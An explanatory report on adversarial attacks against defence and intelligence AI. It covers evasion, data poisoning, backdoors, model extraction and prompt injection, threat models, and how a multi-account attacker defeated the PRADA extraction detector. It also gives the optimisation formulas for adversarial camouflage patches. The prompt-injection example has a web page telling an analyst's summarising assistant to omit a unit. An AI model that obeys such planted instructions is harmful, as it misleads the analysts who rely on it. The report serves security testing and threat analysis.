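# Adversarial Robustness of Defence and Intelligence AI: Threat Models, Testing Standards and Performance in the Field

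## AI in defence and intelligence, and the ways it can be attacked

Armed forces and intelligence agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to find targets in pictures, sort intercepted signals, steer vehicles and advise commanders. Nearly all of this software uses machine learning, in which a program learns to tell a tank from a lorry, for example, by deriving rules from many examples rather than following rules written by people. An opponent who understands that process can exploit it. *Adversarial robustness* is how well a system keeps performing when someone deliberately tries to make it fail.

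The study of such attempts is called adversarial machine learning. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) counted more than 11,354 papers on it in a single preprint archive between 2021 and July 2024. Their paper, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, is a taxonomy of attacks, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as voluntary guidance. Most of the attacks in it have civilian targets such as spam filters, road-sign readers and face recognition. How much of this research applies to an army in the field depends first on what the military systems are.

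### Four kinds of system in use

Target recognition software marks the objects in an image, such as tanks and launchers. The image may come from a drone's camera, a satellite, or synthetic-aperture radar, which builds a picture from radio echoes and so works at night and through cloud. Ukraine's software detects Russian hardware in 2.2 seconds, according to *What Can Ukraine’s Battlefield AI Do?*, an article from the state-backed outlet UNITED24 Media. The director of the US National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which runs the country's spy satellites, told an industry conference in May 2026 that AI should improve the agency's ability to monitor adversary activity (NRO, 2026).

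AI can help with two jobs in handling intercepted signals, which are identifying the type of transmitter a radio emission comes from and finding the few messages worth an analyst's time. DeepSig's *Real time RF data classification and identification at PCC5* reports that the company's software classified unknown radio signals in real time at Project Convergence Capstone 5, a US Army exercise. The Army began putting machine-learning prototypes into its electronic-warfare equipment in 2018 because new sensors had given officers more signals than they could sift, according to the U.S. Army's *Army integrates artificial intelligence and machine learning for electronic warfare* (2018). The National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign communications for the United States, wants AI to help find the messages that matter. *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (DiMolfetta,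 2026) reports that an official expects tasks that take days or weeks to go much faster.

An autonomous vehicle has to act on its recognition software's output. Vasyl Martyshchenko's *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»* (roughly, "Found it, hit it, and now without the operator"), a Radio Svoboda report, quotes a user of Ukrainian drone software who says it picks out a target from a kilometre away, which the user may not even be able to see, and guides the drone onto it. Ground vehicles that steer by camera also depend on recognition software. Vassilev and colleagues cite cases in which altered images made self-driving vehicles swerve into the oncoming lane.

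Decision-support systems gather data and recommend actions to commanders or analysts. The newest include language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text to summarise, answer questions and draft. The best-known example is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the US Department of Defense. It merges data streams and intelligence from separate systems and speeds up the choice of targets. Officials said Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, and credited it with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). A month later, the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry,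 2026) says that US Central Command used Anthropic's language model Claude on Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

These figures measure speed and volume. They do not show how often the outputs were right, or how often they would be right if an opponent were trying to corrupt them.

### How a model learns, and why odd inputs fool it

A model is a very large formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. In the *training stage*, developers feed it examples with the correct answers, such as thousands of photographs labelled "tank" or "lorry". A training algorithm repeatedly compares the model's output with the label, computes a score for how wrong the output was (the *loss*), and adjusts every parameter slightly to lower that score. Developers then test the model on examples they had held back. If they are satisfied with the results, they move to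 the *deployment stage*, in which the model receives new, unlabelled pictures.

A model trained with this procedure may not rely on the features a person would use. A person recognises a tank by its turret, gun and tracks, but training reinforces any statistical regularity that separates the two piles of photographs, including faint textures that a person would not notice. Vassilev and colleagues suggest that image models may be so easy to fool because some of the features they depend on do not match human perception. Researchers have also proposed other explanations.

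The attacker's method is close to training run in reverse. Training asks how to change the parameters so that the loss falls. Someone who holds a copy of the model can hold the parameters still and compute how to change the *picture* so that the answer changes. In the version that made the problem famous, in 2013, the attacker looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \lVert \delta \rVert_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+\delta)=t$$

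Here *x* is the original picture, *δ* the change to it, *f* the model and *t* the label the attacker wants. The double bars denote the overall size of the change. Even a small photograph has tens of thousands of pixels, so changes too faint to notice in any one pixel can add up to a large effect on the model's output, while a person still sees a tank.

Language models can also be attacked through the text they are given. Ordinary software can keep a command separate from the data it works on, but a language model receives both as one stream of text. When a user asks it to summarise a document, the model may treat an instruction inside the document as part of the request.

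### The NIST taxonomy

Vassilev and colleagues separate predictive models, which classify or estimate, from generative models, which produce text or images. For each type, they sort attacks by the stage at which the attacker acts and by the attacker's goal, required capabilities and knowledge. Security specialists call a description of an attacker's goals, knowledge, access and resources a *threat model*. The taxonomy's headings cover all of these except resources.

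The stage of an attack is either training or deployment, as above. The attacker's goals come from older practice in computer security. An attack on *availability* stops the system from giving timely and reliable service, for instance by feeding it inputs that take far too long to process. An attack on *integrity* makes it produce wrong outputs that suit the attacker. *Privacy*, in this literature, includes the secrecy of the model itself as well as of its training data. Some attacks can establish whether a particular record was in the training set. If an opponent learned in this way that a recogniser had trained on pictures of a remote airfield, they would also learn that the other side's satellites had been looking there. Generative models are also open to *misuse*, in which someone gets round the owner's restrictions on outputs. Misuse matters more where outsiders can type to the model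 than where the only users are the owner's own staff.

The scheme lists six attacker capabilities for predictive models. An attacker may control some of the training data, the model's parameters, the source code, or the inputs the model receives once deployed (termed "testing data"). An attacker may also be able to query the model and read its answers. The sixth, "label limit", is really a restriction, because the attacker can add examples to the training set but cannot choose their labels. For generative models, the scheme also includes control of resources, which is the power to alter documents or web pages that the model will later read.

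War changes the usual ranking of these capabilities. Control over inputs may require some access to the system in a civilian setting, but a military opponent has it from the start because the system observes the opponent's own tanks and transmissions. The other capabilities mostly require access to suppliers, networks or data.

Attacks differ in how much the attacker knows about the target. In a *white-box attack* the attacker knows everything about it, including its design and training data. Few real attackers know this much, and the main reason given for studying the case is to test a system against the worst possible adversary. The definition also covers the *adaptive attack*, which is designed with the particular defence in mind. In a *black-box attack* the attacker has no access to the model's internals and can at most query it. Recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000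 queries to fool a classifier. In a *grey-box attack* the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the design but not the parameters.

Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical because they use interfaces that are open for normal use. This fits commercial services on the internet, but the recogniser inside a missile has no such interface, and an enemy may never be able to query it. An attacker without query access has to rely on *attack transfer*, which means training a substitute model and building an attack on it that may also work against the real one. It often does, apparently because models trained for the same task learn similar boundaries between their categories. "Black-box" therefore covers both attackers who can query the model a thousand times and attackers who cannot query it at all, and results for the first group are fairly weak evidence about the second.

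### The main attacks

The military examples in this table are invented, to show what each term means.

| Attack | What the attacker does | Military illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Changes what a trained model receives as input so that it gives a wrong output | A crew paints a pattern on a launcher, and a drone's software labels it a lorry |
| Data poisoning | Corrupts the training data so that the model learns something the attacker wants | An opponent seeds public image collections with mislabelled pictures of its newest vehicle |
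| Backdoor | Plants hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present | A recogniser finds every tank except those that carry one particular marking |
| Model extraction | Copies a model's behaviour by sending it queries and learning from the answers | Someone with a login to a contractor's signal classifier builds a working imitation |
| Prompt injection | Hides instructions in material that a language model reads and then follows | A web page tells the assistant that summarises it for an analyst to leave out one unit |

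The classes of attack overlap, and one can enable another. Poisoning is the usual way to plant a backdoor, though a supplier can also plant one by tampering with the model or its code. An attacker who uses poisoning must first get the poisoned examples into the training set and then, perhaps years later, show the trigger to the deployed system. Poisoning without a trigger can make the whole model worse or target a few chosen cases.

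Extraction is usually a step towards another attack. The copy need not be exact. If it performs about as well as the original, the attacker can develop white-box attacks with full knowledge of the copy's internals, then use them on the real target. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish direct prompt injection, in which the user types the hostile instruction, from indirect prompt injection, in which a third party plants it in a document. The table lists the indirect form, which is more worrying for an intelligence service because the user is the victim.

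### Attack, error and distribution shift

AI models can also fail without being attacked. *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy*, a 2025 slide presentation by Vassilev, divides the risks of AI into inherent ones, such as errors, invented answers and faulty code, and adversarial ones, which come from deliberate acts. The NIST taxonomy covers only adversarial risks.

*Distribution shift*, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use, falls between the two. GovCIO Media's *AI Helping to Refine Intelligence Analysis* gives the example of face-recognition software trained only on pictures of people with certain hair or skin. The software behaves unpredictably on other people, even though no one has attacked it.

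An image recogniser might label a missile launcher as a lorry for several reasons. The launcher may have stood at an awkward angle, and the model gets a few such pictures wrong every day. The training pictures may all have dated from summer, while this launcher stood in snow. Or the crew may have painted the launcher with a pattern computed to produce that label. The output is the same in each case, but different tests would have given warning of it.

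For ordinary error, testers draw a fair sample of the conditions they expect and count the mistakes. For distribution shift that sample is no use, since it repeats the gap in the training data; they have to go and collect pictures in snow, or from the new sensor, and count again. For an attack, counting over any sample of naturally occurring pictures misses the point, because the pictures that matter do not occur naturally. Somebody has to go looking for them. If *P* stands for the expected conditions, *Q* for the new ones, and *A(x)* for everything the attacker could turn the scene *x* into, the three quantities are

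$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}[\mathrm{err}(x)], \qquad \mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}[\mathrm{err}(x)], \qquad \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\Big[\max_{x'\in A(x)} \mathrm{err}(x')\Big]$$

The first two are averages. The last involves a search for the worst case, so its value depends on the threat model, *A(x)*. A tester who allows the attacker too little or searches badly will report that a system is robust even if it is not.

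A deliberate attack can also cause more errors than ordinary inaccuracy. A recogniser that mislabels 2 per cent of vehicles will, on average, get one wrong in a column of fifty, but if a painted pattern fools it on one vehicle, the opponent can paint all fifty. Vassilev and colleagues describe similar digital alterations, in which a single pattern causes mistakes when added to most images and works across models of different design.

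In practice, attacks and distribution shift overlap more than their formal definitions suggest. An opponent who lays smoke or smears mud on a vehicle is causing a distribution shift on purpose. Real attackers seem to favour such crude methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe a case in which researchers examined 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 deliberate evasions. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without computing anything, so a test that tried only optimised patterns would have missed all 100.

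Poisoning that degrades the whole model usually shows in ordinary accuracy figures. A backdoor planted by poisoning may not affect those figures, because the model can stay accurate on pictures without the trigger.

### Testing during development and testing in use

*Developmental testing* takes place while engineers are still building a system. They have the parameters and training data, so this is the natural time for white-box attacks and for finding faults that are still easy to fix. *Operational testing* has typical users try the system under realistic conditions, including weather, decoys and operator fatigue, to find out whether a unit can do its job with it. A model that passed every engineering test may still fail at this stage because its users trust it too much or switch it off.

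The military can begin fielding a system before the test report comes out. *Terrestrial Layer System Brigade Combat Team (TLS BCT)*, from the Pentagon's Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), gives the dates for one Army signals-intelligence and electronic-warfare system. Soldiers tried a portable version in an operational demonstration in November 2023. It entered rapid fielding in April 2024, and DOT&E published its report on the demonstration in May. The report is classified, so the public does not know how the system performed.

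Older military systems did one task and stayed fixed, so a test result remained valid until the system or its surroundings changed. Generative models, including language models, do many tasks and change constantly. Kane and Chaudhry argue that this makes testing once and deploying indefinitely obsolete. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy nevertheless requires it to adopt the most advanced models within 30 days of release.

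## Who the attackers are and which parts of a system they can reach

A threat model for a military system starts with a diagram of the system. The analyst traces the path from sensor to decision, marks every place where someone could interfere, and asks which opponents could reach each one. The analyst then asks what those opponents want, what they know and what they would be willing to spend. Analysts who instead start from a published attack and look for a system it might work on tend to end up with threats that nobody is in a position to carry out.

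Attackers also differ too much for a single threat model to cover them all. An artillery crew wants a drone's detector to miss its launcher the same day, and can hide it with paint, nets and a tree line. An intelligence service may want the same detector to fail in three years, and can bribe a contractor. A detector that withstands one may still fail against the other.

### Eight points of attack

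*Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025) presented a drawing of this kind to organisations that might join SABER, a US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) programme that attacks the military's own AI to find its weaknesses. In the drawing, several sensors feed a pipeline that takes in, stores and sorts data. Developers use the data to train a model, which they then evaluate and package. The finished model goes to the *inference engine*, the computer that runs it on live sensor data. Bastian numbers eight places along this route where an attacker could act, and classes the weaknesses as cyber, electronic-warfare, physical or digital. The access requirements in the table depend on where each place is along the route.

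| Place | What the attacker does there | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The scene, during data collection | Arranges what the sensors see, so that misleading examples enter the training data | Physical presence where the other side is collecting |
| 2. The sensors | Blinds them or feeds them false signals | Electronic, or physical at close range |
| 3. The link from sensor to database | Corrupts the data on the way | Electronic for a radio link, network for a cable |
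| 4. The database | Enters it and changes pictures or labels | Network, or supply-chain through a data vendor |
| 5. The model | Alters its parameters or swaps the file | Network or supply-chain |
| 6. The live feed to the deployed model | Degrades what the model receives | Electronic or network |
| 7. The model's answers | Sends queries to copy the model or reconstruct its training data | A login, or a network route to the interface |
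| 8. The scene, in use | Displays a backdoor's trigger or an *adversarial patch*, a printed or painted pattern computed to make a vision model fail | Physical control of whatever the sensor is looking at |

Altering the scene during data collection is much harder than altering it once the system is in use, because the attacker has to guess when the other side is gathering training pictures and then hope that an analyst mislabels them. Unlike a patch, a backdoor's trigger works only if an earlier attack has planted the backdoor.

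Electronic access depends mostly on distance. A jammer near the front can reach a drone's radio link but not the database behind it. To reach the database or the model, an attacker needs access to the network or the supply chain. The supply chain is attractive because the system's owner installs the compromised component for the attacker. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, describe how developers use pre-trained models, public or commercial datasets, software libraries and specialised chips made by others. In early 2024 researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. Others that exploited the same flaw were still being found a year later.

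The drawing shows where an attack could enter, but not whether any state intends to attempt one. Bastian's slides state that nobody had yet practically demonstrated adversarial attacks on AI in operational settings, and that most academic work ignored both physically feasible attacks and the pipeline as a whole.

### What states have written

The most developed public writing on attacking military AI is Chinese. CNA (2021), a US research organisation, noted that Chinese writers stressed that "intelligent warfare" depends on data, algorithms and computing power. The People's Liberation Army (PLA) has since treated all three as targets. Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* describes a "counter-AI" scheme that appeared in *PLA Daily*, the army's newspaper. According to the scheme, the most reliable way to break an opponent's AI is to attack all three at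 once.

Attacks on data include slipping corrupted examples into the opponent's files, and fitting a vehicle with coatings and emitters that imitate another vehicle's radar, heat and visual signatures, or even its engine vibration. The PLA would attack algorithms with crafted inputs that confuse a model or send it on fruitless searches. It would attack computing power by striking data centres and communications links, or by flooding the area with electromagnetic noise so that the opponent's computers waste capacity on it. A 2024 study by PLA researchers also lists backdoors and adversarial attacks by name.

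The attacks on data and algorithms cover most of DARPA's eight points. The points leave out the destruction of a data centre because Bastian's programme counts only attacks that make the AI itself misbehave, but a Chinese planner has no reason to limit themselves to those.

PLA authors also worry about attacks on their own AI. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 100 articles from 16 PLA-affiliated journals, published between January 2024 and July 2025. The fears it identifies include backdoors, strikes on computing centres and power plants, and fake signals, maps and videos made to deceive the PLA's AI. Scholars at the PLA Army Research Institute have developed a framework for rating how vulnerable the PLA's various AI systems are. Wang and colleagues warn that the journals may not represent what units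 do. They found only conceptual discussion of using AI to speed up battlefield decisions, and no evidence of concrete applications.

Writers elsewhere recommend similar measures. The C4ISRNET opinion article *US must develop measures to counter Chinese artificial intelligence* (2025) calls for a US doctrine that would include polluting Chinese language models and using radio-frequency weapons against the hardware they run on. The Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025) argues for poisoning adversaries' training data under the US law on covert action. *A Study of the Transformation in PLA Wargaming*, by 張 in a Taiwanese naval journal, urges Taiwan's navy to use data pollution and tactical deception against the PLA's decision-making AI. These are proposals rather than official doctrine, so they are weaker evidence of intent than an article in an army's own newspaper, which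 is in turn weaker evidence than an order.

All sides have a growing incentive to attack military AI because there is more of it. In *The Data Is the Target*, Probasco (2026) lists Russia, China, Israel and the United States as adopters of AI decision support, and sees data corruption becoming a military strategy as a result.

### Exercises and procurement

The best-known Chinese exercise took place at Zhurihe, a training ground in the Gobi Desert. Defense One reports that the Red side scattered decoy guns and imitation unit signatures across the range, and Blue's sensors and AI-assisted targeting mistook them for real batteries. Blue gave away its own positions when it fired, and Red had destroyed more than half of Blue's fire units by the time exercise control called a halt.

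The story shows that PLA units rehearse against opponents who use AI. It is poor evidence about the AI itself, because the account does not separate the software's mistakes from its users' mistakes, and decoy guns fooled artillery officers long before such software existed. In an August 2023 drill, an air force drone regiment had to sort "real and fake targets". The drill trained pilots to see through deception, and no one has described any model that it tested.

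Procurement documents indicate what the PLA will pay for. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) drew on more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They used keywords and a language model to select the requests from a larger collection, translated them with the model, and read a large subset by hand. None of the requests was for a major weapon system. Most had small budgets, and many allowed only three to six months for delivery, which suggests that the PLA was seeking prototypes.

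Much of what the PLA asked for would help its own AI withstand deception. Its requests included better recognition of camouflaged personnel, help for missiles in telling targets from background clutter, algorithms to counteract jamming, and AI tools to detect backdoors in computer networks (hidden ways into a system, which differ from backdoors in a model). For offensive use, it requested a library of algorithms for interfering with communications, and systems to make deepfakes, which mainly deceive people rather than AI.

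Probasco and colleagues report no request for a tool to attack an opponent's AI models. The procurement requests therefore differ from the doctrine in the newspapers, but this is only limited evidence that the army is not seeking such tools. The collection contains only unclassified documents, aimed largely at companies that have not worked with the military before, and an army would probably not advertise to them for a way into Maven. The study also does not count requests by technique, so readers cannot tell from it how much effort goes to deception compared with anything else.

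Chinese companies sell equipment that could be used to fool AI systems. Defense One lists an inflatable full-size radar vehicle with remote-controlled moving parts, camouflage that works against radar, infrared and ordinary cameras, and software from RealAI that builds test cases to fool models. RealAI markets the software for defence, but a tool that finds inputs a model handles badly is equally useful to an attacker.

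### Wartime use

Deception is routine in the war in Ukraine. *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026) describes Russian strike packages that mix armed drones with unarmed ones made of foam or wood. A lens in each decoy returns a radar echo close enough to an armed drone's that air defences treat the decoy as a threat. According to media reports, decoys made up half of the swarms. Each decoy costs less than $10,000, while a Western interceptor missile costs several hundred thousand to several million dollars. Ukraine now makes long-range decoys of its own.

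Maurin also took part in a smaller deception, at a command post in Pokrovsk on 5 January 2025. His unit did not know whether the Russians had captured a trench that its men were due to occupy the next day. He knew the Russians were listening, so he radioed for help, pretending to be in the trench. The unit got its answer two minutes later, when a drone's thermal camera showed two men coming out of a bunker with a third, unarmed person to search the trench.

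In both cases the deception fooled a radar or a person. Maurin, who now runs a company that develops decoys, says that their effect on automated classifiers is his proposal and that he has not observed it. He adds that the effect might not last, because a system trained on confirmed examples of a decoy will learn to label it as one. Chinascope summarises a January 2026 *People's Daily* article which holds that AI-driven electronic warfare is already moving from theory to deployment, but this is a general claim from a party newspaper, with no attack documented. None of these sources contradicts what Bastian wrote in 2025.

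### How an attacker learns about a model

An artillery crew that wants to fool a model with paint must know something about the model to choose the pattern. The most direct way to learn this is to capture a copy. A drone that steers itself after losing its radio link has to carry its model on board, so attackers who recover one intact may be able to extract the parameters, unless its makers have encrypted them well. They would also have the same version that the drone runs. Developers usually compress a model before loading it onto a small computer, as Smith and Ingram explain, and the compressed version can behave slightly differently from the original.

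Spies can also steal a model's parameters, or *weights*, from wherever the developer keeps them. Feldman (2026), in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, points out that an intelligence service does not need to hack in from abroad if a company from its country can rent a neighbouring server in the same data centre.

Attackers can learn a good deal about some military models from public sources. Few armed forces train a large model from scratch. Most adapt a *base model* that a company has already trained. If that model is *open-weight*, meaning the company has published its parameters, an opponent can download it too. The adapted version will differ from the base model, but perhaps not by much, and attacks developed on the base model may also work on the adapted one. RAND has measured how much this kind of partial knowledge helps an attacker.

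Open-weight models can expose both China's military and users abroad to attack. CSET's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* reports that the PLA is adopting commercially available language models from leading Chinese developers, and Probasco and colleagues found requests for DeepSeek models, whose weights anyone can download. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, warns that the spread of Chinese open-weight models abroad gives Chinese intelligence more systems it could attack.

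If the weights are secret, an attacker can still use model extraction, which has better evidence of real use than anything else in DARPA's drawing. In September 2026 three US agencies, the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA, warned of large-scale Chinese *distillation* of American models, which means training a new model on the answers of an existing one. They called the tactics "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" (Kelley, 2026, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*). Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, argues that because Pentagon systems run on publicly released models, an adversary can copy the logic of those models without breaking into the Pentagon. The copy would not include the military's own data or the software built round the model, but an adversary could still practise on it.

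Companies try to detect extraction by watching for unusual patterns of queries. In *AI Model Extraction Attacks*, Schwarzer, Loevenich and colleagues (2026) tested one well-known detector, PRADA, against an attacker who uses many accounts. PRADA raises an alarm when the spacing between one client's successive queries departs from the bell curve that ordinary use produces. It needs at least 50 queries from a client to make this comparison. The target was a small network that reads handwritten digits with 98.4 per cent accuracy, and the attacker was limited to 2,500 queries.

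| Attacker and defence | Share of alarms that were correct | Share of attack queries caught | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One client, PRADA watching each client | 100% | 46.2% | 63.2% |
| 400 clients taking turns, same defence | No correct alarms | 0% | 0% |
| 400 clients, PRADA watching all traffic together | 100% | 83.1% | 90.8% |
| The same, with attack queries hidden in 99% ordinary traffic | 1.0% | 99.3% | 2.0% |

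The F1 score combines the two columns before it into one figure and is high only when both are high. With 400 clients, each client sent only six or seven queries. PRADA needs 50 before it runs its test, so the test never ran. Pooling all the traffic gave it enough queries. The attackers then mixed their queries with harmless ones, so that about one query in a hundred was hostile. About one alarm in a hundred was correct, which is no better than picking queries at random, because the detector was flagging nearly everything.

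The result holds for defences that look only at query statistics, and it should worry anyone who relies on one. It applies less widely to military systems than the paper suggests. Hiding 2,500 queries at that ratio takes roughly 250,000 queries in total, and an attacker using 400 accounts on a closed military network would need 400 sets of credentials. A digit reader is also far simpler than a vehicle detector, which would probably take many more queries to copy. Schwarzer and colleagues report how often the defence detected the theft, but not how good the stolen copy was. Their scenario best fits a commercial model on the open internet, which is also where the US agencies saw the copying.

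### Ordinary sabotage or quiet corruption

Smith and Ingram argue that an attacker who has reached the network will often find a cyberattack on the AI part of a system more practical than the mathematical attacks in the research literature. The attacker can delete the model, or slow the computer until its answers come too late. The history of AI supply-chain attacks supports their argument, including two cases in which attackers used AI software to deliver ordinary malware. The malicious models on Hugging Face exploited a flaw that let a model file run code on the computer that opened it. In late 2022, a counterfeit component of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, collected user names and files and sent them to the attacker.

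The reply turns on what happens afterwards. When the screen goes dead, the crew notice at once, go back to binoculars and call the engineers. If the detector merely starts to miss one kind of launcher, they may go on trusting it for months. Suppose that sabotage stops a detector completely for two days, while corruption makes it miss an extra 5 per cent of launchers. Counting only missed launchers, corruption does more damage once it has lasted longer than

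$$\frac{2\ \text{days} \times 100\%}{5\%} = 40\ \text{days}$$

The formula overstates the harm from sabotage in that a crew without a detector still finds some launchers by eye. But it also leaves out the saboteur's choice of which two days to disrupt. If they are the first two days of an invasion, the following month will matter little. Retraining or replacing the model may also remove the corruption, and the attacker, who gets little confirmation that it is working, may not find out that it has gone.

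Sabotage and corruption overlap more than this argument implies. Bastian's programme explicitly includes attacks that get in by ordinary cyber or electronic means and then make the AI misbehave. Smith and Ingram see attackers' aims shifting the same way, towards flooding a system with false alarms or lowering its accuracy. An intruder might also do neither and just read the intelligence passing through, since visible damage risks losing the access. Sabotage seems likelier at the start of an offensive, and corruption more plausible in peacetime, against systems that run for years without anyone checking their answers against the truth. Most of the soldiers a drone is looking for cannot get onto the network, so they can do neither.

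### A threat model for a drone's vehicle detector

In a hypothetical case, an army flies small drones with an onboard detector that draws boxes around vehicles in the video. An operator looks mainly at what the detector has boxed. An opposing artillery brigade wants its launchers to go unnoticed.

| Element | Entry |
|---|---|
| Goal | The detector leaves a launcher unmarked for the whole of a drone's pass, in at least eight passes out of ten |
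| Knowledge | An older version of the detector, from a crashed drone, and the name of the open-weight base model. The brigade does not have the current parameters |
| Access | The outside of its own launchers. It cannot reach the drone's link, training data or answers, and has no control over height, angle or light |
| Cost | A month's work for a few specialists, then $300 and two hours per launcher |
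| Number of attempts | Unlimited on the captured copy. Against the current detector, perhaps a dozen designs in a season, each at the risk of a launcher and with no report of what the detector marked |
| Chance of discovery | High within weeks, because the operator sees the same video and a strange pattern draws the eye |

Hiding a launcher for a whole pass is harder than laboratory tests on single pictures suggest. If a pattern beats the detector on one look with probability *m*, and a pass gives *n* independent looks, the launcher stays unmarked with probability *mⁿ*. A pattern that works on 90 per cent of single pictures would survive ten independent looks only 35 per cent of the time. To reach the brigade's target of eight passes in ten, it would have to work on about 98 per cent. Successive video frames resemble one another, so the looks are not fully independent. The true figure for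 the 90 per cent pattern will therefore lie somewhere between 35 and 90 per cent, and a tester has to fly the pass to measure it.

The knowledge entry determines which laboratory attacks are relevant. The brigade does not have the current parameters needed for a white-box attack, and it cannot make the thousand queries that some other attacks require. The closest test would be to develop patterns against the older version of the detector, paint them on a real vehicle and run the current version on footage of the vehicle filmed from the air.

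Cost matters because the brigade has other ways to hide a launcher. Maurin judges a deception by whether the enemy spends more on engaging a decoy than the deceiver spent, and by whether it gives the deceiver freedom of action. If a $200 net hides the launcher just as well as the pattern, the brigade will buy nets and never hire the specialists, so the tester should try nets, mud and plywood dummies too. Discovery also limits how long any of these methods works. Once the army has photographs of the pattern, it can retrain its model, so the brigade has a reason to save its best design for the day of an offensive. The tester should also measure how long the army takes to notice a new pattern and field a corrected model.

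Now suppose an intelligence service gives the brigade a login to the contractor's test server. The brigade can copy the current detector and check its actual output for each pattern before painting anything. Four of the six entries in the threat model change. The contractor's query logs, which the original version left out, become the army's best chance of discovering the attack before the launchers move.

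## Hiding from and deceiving AI that reads sensors

An artillery brigade can try to hide a launcher from a drone's detector with a pattern computed to fool the detector, or with traditional nets, dummies and smoke. Most evidence that such patterns work comes from digital experiments, in which researchers paste the pattern into a stored image. Only a few researchers have printed one, fixed it to a vehicle and photographed it from above, and their results disagree. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) concluded in the RAND study *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* that attacks meant to hide objects pose less risk to the US Department of Defense than academic research implies. Their experiments cover cameras, radar and intercepted speech, and some support that conclusion better than others.

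### Computing an adversarial patch

The 2013 attack looked for the smallest change to a whole picture. With a patch, the attacker may change the pixels as much as they like, but only inside a small area, and must settle on the pattern before knowing what the picture will be. The drone may come from any side, at any height, at noon or at dusk. The usual solution is to choose the pattern with the best average effect over many simulated views, a method called *expectation over transformation*:

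$$P^{*}=\arg\max_{P}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim X,\ t\sim T}\Big[L\big(f(A(P,x,t)),\,y\big)\Big]$$

*P* is the patch, a grid of coloured squares, and *P\** is the best one. The picture *x* is drawn at random from the attacker's collection *X*. The transformation *t* is a random mixture of rotation, size, position and brightness, drawn from the range *T* that the attacker expects. *A* pastes the transformed patch into the picture, *f* is the detector, and *y* is its output without the patch. *L* is the loss, the same measure of error that training minimises, and 𝔼 is the average over pictures and transformations.

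No computer can try every view, so the program takes one picture and one transformation at a time. It pastes in the patch, runs the detector, calculates how to change each square to raise the loss, and changes it slightly. Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues repeated this step 150,000 times for nearly every patch in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022), the technical paper on RAND's camera tests.

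A higher loss only means that the detector is more wrong, and it can be wrong by reporting twenty vehicles that do not exist. An attacker who wants to hide a car needs a narrower goal. Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, therefore had the computer minimise

$$L(P)=\max(S)+\delta\,\mathrm{NPS}(P)+\gamma\,\mathrm{TV}(P)$$

*S* is the set of "objectness" scores, which measure the detector's confidence that each box it considers contains any object. If the highest score is low, so are the others. The non-printability score (NPS) adds up how far each colour in the patch is from the nearest colour a printer can produce. Total variation (TV) adds up the differences between neighbouring squares, which penalises speckle. The weights *δ* and *γ* set how much the two penalties count.

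Smoothness makes an adversarial patch more effective, up to a point. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) varied the smoothness penalty, *γ*, for a patch laid around a car. The patch cut the detector's confidence by 33 per cent with no penalty and by 81 per cent with *γ* at 1. With *γ* at 40, the patch became an almost flat colour and cut confidence by only 47 per cent.

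A patch that must work from every view is much less effective than one fitted to a single picture. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) compared the two in a simulated city, against a model that marks which pixels belong to vehicles. Fitting a separate patch to each picture succeeded on all 24 pictures tested. A single printable patch, optimised for many vehicles and views, succeeded on 42 per cent of the same pictures. No real attacker could use the fitted patches without knowing the exact photograph in advance, but the most striking illustrations in this literature may well show patches of that kind.

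### How much of the pattern reaches the camera

The satellite pictures in one of RAND's training sets have a resolution of 30 centimetres per pixel, so a car 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide covers about 15 by 6 pixels, and a one-metre patch on its roof covers about 3 by 3. If the attacker computed the patch as a grid of 256 by 256 squares, each pixel averages the colours of a block about 77 squares wide. The model receives about nine pixels of blended colour, which may still affect its output, as any odd-coloured roof might, but no longer contain the optimised pattern.

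Hartnett and colleagues at RAND computed a patch of 160 by 160 pixels, which in the satellite pictures would cover a square of ground 48 metres on a side, but they printed it 1.2 metres wide, about forty times too small. Their larger patch, at 320 pixels, would have needed to be 96 metres wide. This is consistent with the RAND report's remark that Red, the hiding side, might have to paint patches the size of football fields.

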